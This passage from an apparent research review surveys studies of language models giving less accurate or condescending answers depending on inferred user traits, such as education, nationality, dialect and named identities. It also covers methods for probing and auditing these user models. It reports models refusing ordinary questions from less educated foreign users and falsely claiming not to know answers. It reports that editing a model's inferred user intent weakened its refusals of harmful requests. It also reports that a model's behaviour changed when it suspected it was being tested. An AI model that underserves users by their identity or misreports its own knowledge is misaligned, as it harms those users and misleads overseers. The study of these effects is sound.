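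Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B on 817 TruthfulQA questions and 1,000 school science questions from SciQ. They put a short biography of the user before each question and included a control with no biography. One biography described Dr. Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston. Another described Alexei, who came from a small Russian village, had little schooling and wrote broken English. On TruthfulQA, all three models did significantly worse for the less educated users than in the control. Claude also refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% in the control. In one refusal, it called a question "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village".

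Alexei differs from Dr. Williams in his English as well as his education, so the researchers also wrote pairs of biographies with closely matched wording and identical hobbies. Claude's accuracy on SciQ was 94.1% for the educated American and 91.7% for the uneducated one, but 94.8% and 69.3% for their Iranian counterparts. Writing style can't easily explain a 25-point gap between matched texts. The model responded to what the biography said about the person, and to the combination of schooling and country more than to either alone.

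Other results suggest that the biographies distracted the model. Llama's accuracy on SciQ was 88.7% with no biography, 74.3% for the uneducated American and 67.4% for the highly educated American. An estimate of the user's education can't explain why accuracy was lower for the more educated user. GPT-4 showed no significant differences on the matched biographies.

*Who's Asking?* (Akpinar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on five sets of factual questions, adding descriptions of the user that were either relevant or irrelevant to the question. The irrelevant descriptions caused most of the loss in accuracy, mainly in older models. On trivia questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 87.6% to 60.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell only from 92.8% to 92.3%, though it lost 9 points on biomedical questions. Claimed authority had no consistent effect.

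They also examined 2,000 cases in which describing the user changed whether the answer was right. In 868 of them, a model claimed not to know something that it answered correctly when no user was described. This is a failure of honesty because the model misreports its own knowledge. In one case, an orthodontist asked which river flows through the Iron Gate gorge, and the model replied that its own knowledge was in dentistry. It had confused the user's knowledge with its own, which clearly fails the fifth test. A model that represented the orthodontist as not knowing the river would have had a reason to name it.

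The most worrying possibility is that a model gives wrong answers to people who won't check them, which Choi and colleagues list among the risks of user models. Akpinar and colleagues compared users described as sceptical with users described as credulous. Claude 3 Sonnet answered 78.3% of trivia questions correctly for the sceptics and 49.4% for the credulous. The gap probably doesn't reflect exploitation, because the credulous users often got lectures about critical thinking instead of answers, which wouldn't help a model slip errors past them. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the gap on these questions disappeared.

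### Bad answers from style alone

Studies from 2025 and 2026 changed only how the question was written and described no user. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Individual and Combined Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos*, rewrote exam questions as a beginner in English might write them, imitating speakers of eight languages. ChatGPT-5.2 answered 85.7% of the original MMLU questions correctly but only 69% to 74% of the rewritten ones. Heavy typing errors in otherwise standard English lowered its score by about 5 points. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) found drops of 7 to 20 points on MMLU for questions in Singaporean and African American English, counting only questions the models had got right in standard English. Counting only those questions exaggerates the drop, because a model that guessed right once will often guess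 wrong the next time.

The same thing happens with everyday writing tasks. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) translated real Chinese requests into English at controlled levels of skill and gave 5,000 of the resulting prompts to 34 open models. The replies echoed the prompts' weak organisation and poor vocabulary, but not their spelling mistakes. Each extra point of skill on a four-point scale raised reply quality by 0.04 to 0.14 points out of 5, depending on the kind of skill. Human checkers gave a sample of the translations 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so lost meaning probably explains only part of the effect.

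So unequal answers don't require a user model. A model may understand a badly written question less well, as Liu and colleagues suggest for one of their tests, or match its quality in the answer. But writing style could also affect answers by changing the model's estimate of the user. *Language Models Model Us* found that GPT-3.5 could tell with 79% accuracy whether someone had been to college from about 300 words of their dating profile, compared with 56% for always guessing the most common answer. A simple experiment would separate these explanations by giving the model the same beginner's English twice, once as the user's own question and once after the line "One of my students wrote this, and I'd like to check the answer." If accuracy recovers in the second version, the model's estimate of the user was lowering it, and if not, the text itself was.

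The explanation Poole-Dayan and colleagues offer for their results doesn't require malice either. Raters who know little about a topic tend to prefer answers that confirm what they already believe, so training on their ratings would reward less accurate answers to people like them. To give less accurate answers only to such people, the model would need only a cue that it is talking to one of them.

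### Reading the user model or comparing answers

If adaptation runs through an explicit user model, someone can inspect it. Developers could read it with a probe or decoder, show it to the user as the dashboard did, and let her correct it. Such inspection is no longer limited to small models. An article in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a method that turns a model's activations into sentences and then reconstructs the activations from those sentences. For models including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, the sentences mentioned user traits such as gender or occupation. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalised models drift from the facts towards what a user has previously said, and uses a probe on the activations to judge when this is happening and intervene.

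Correcting a user model is riskier than reading it. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* reports that changing the user's inferred intent from hostile to harmless cut Llama's refusals of the same harmful requests from 98% to 62%, so anyone who can edit the user model can weaken the language model's safeguards. The paper also found that four traits it had treated as separate, including hostile intent and scepticism about AI, lay along almost the same direction (average similarity 0.91). A dashboard might show a slider for each trait, but moving one would move the others, so a user who marked herself as a sceptic would also make the model treat her as more hostile.

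If a model instead follows scattered cues, there is nothing to display, and a developer can find the problem only by comparing answers across users. Fang, Xu and colleagues (2026) do this for open-ended questions in *DRIFTLENS*. They sort each step of a model's written reasoning by the value it appeals to, and compare the sequence with and without stored facts about the user, such as her age, occupation or disability. In all four models they tested, the stored facts shifted the reasoning by a medium to large amount, while the final answers looked fluent and plausible. Because there is no correct answer to compare against, the method can't show which version was better.

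Comparison also needs large samples. Suppose a developer wants to detect a fall in accuracy from 94% to 92%, about the size of Claude's gap between the two American users. With the usual settings (a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching a real difference), the number of questions needed for each group is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{16\times 0.93\times 0.07}{0.02^2} \approx 2{,}600$$

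where $p$ is the average accuracy and $d$ the difference. Asking both groups the same questions reduces the number. But testing one trait at a time would underestimate effects like Claude's, which was large only for a user who was both Iranian and poorly educated. The 13 traits in the Belief Self-Distillation study, with two to six values each, make about 2.8 million combinations. The developer would also have to convey each trait in several ways, since Weeber and colleagues showed that the choice of cue can change the result.

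Some effects depend on particular people. Zhong and colleagues found that Claude was 7.3 points less likely to treat a borderline request as suspicious when it came from Amanda Askell than from an ordinary user, and 14 points more likely when it came from the linguist and AI critic Emily Bender. On GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, Askell ranked 45th of 280 for the size of the effect, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, ranked first. A developer who tests with invented names would miss these effects, and a list of sensitive names from one model wouldn't transfer to another.

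Reading the model's written reasoning cannot replace these methods. When Zhong and colleagues described a user's job as testing Claude for misaligned behaviour, Claude often mentioned the user or the possibility of a test in its reasoning, and the description's effects shrank when they switched reasoning off. But the effects of recognised names mostly persisted without reasoning. If a model is trained not to voice its guesses about people, those guesses may keep their influence while becoming harder to inspect, as the Belief Self-Distillation study warns.

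Showing users the profile that an assistant has stored about them is easier and worth doing, but the disclosure would be incomplete. In Zhong and colleagues' tests on GLM-5.2, a well-known AI figure's name, job and e-mail address together lowered the model's confidence in its own behaviour by 1.4 points, and the e-mail address alone lowered it by 0.8. A user could delete her entire profile and still leave more than half of that effect in place.
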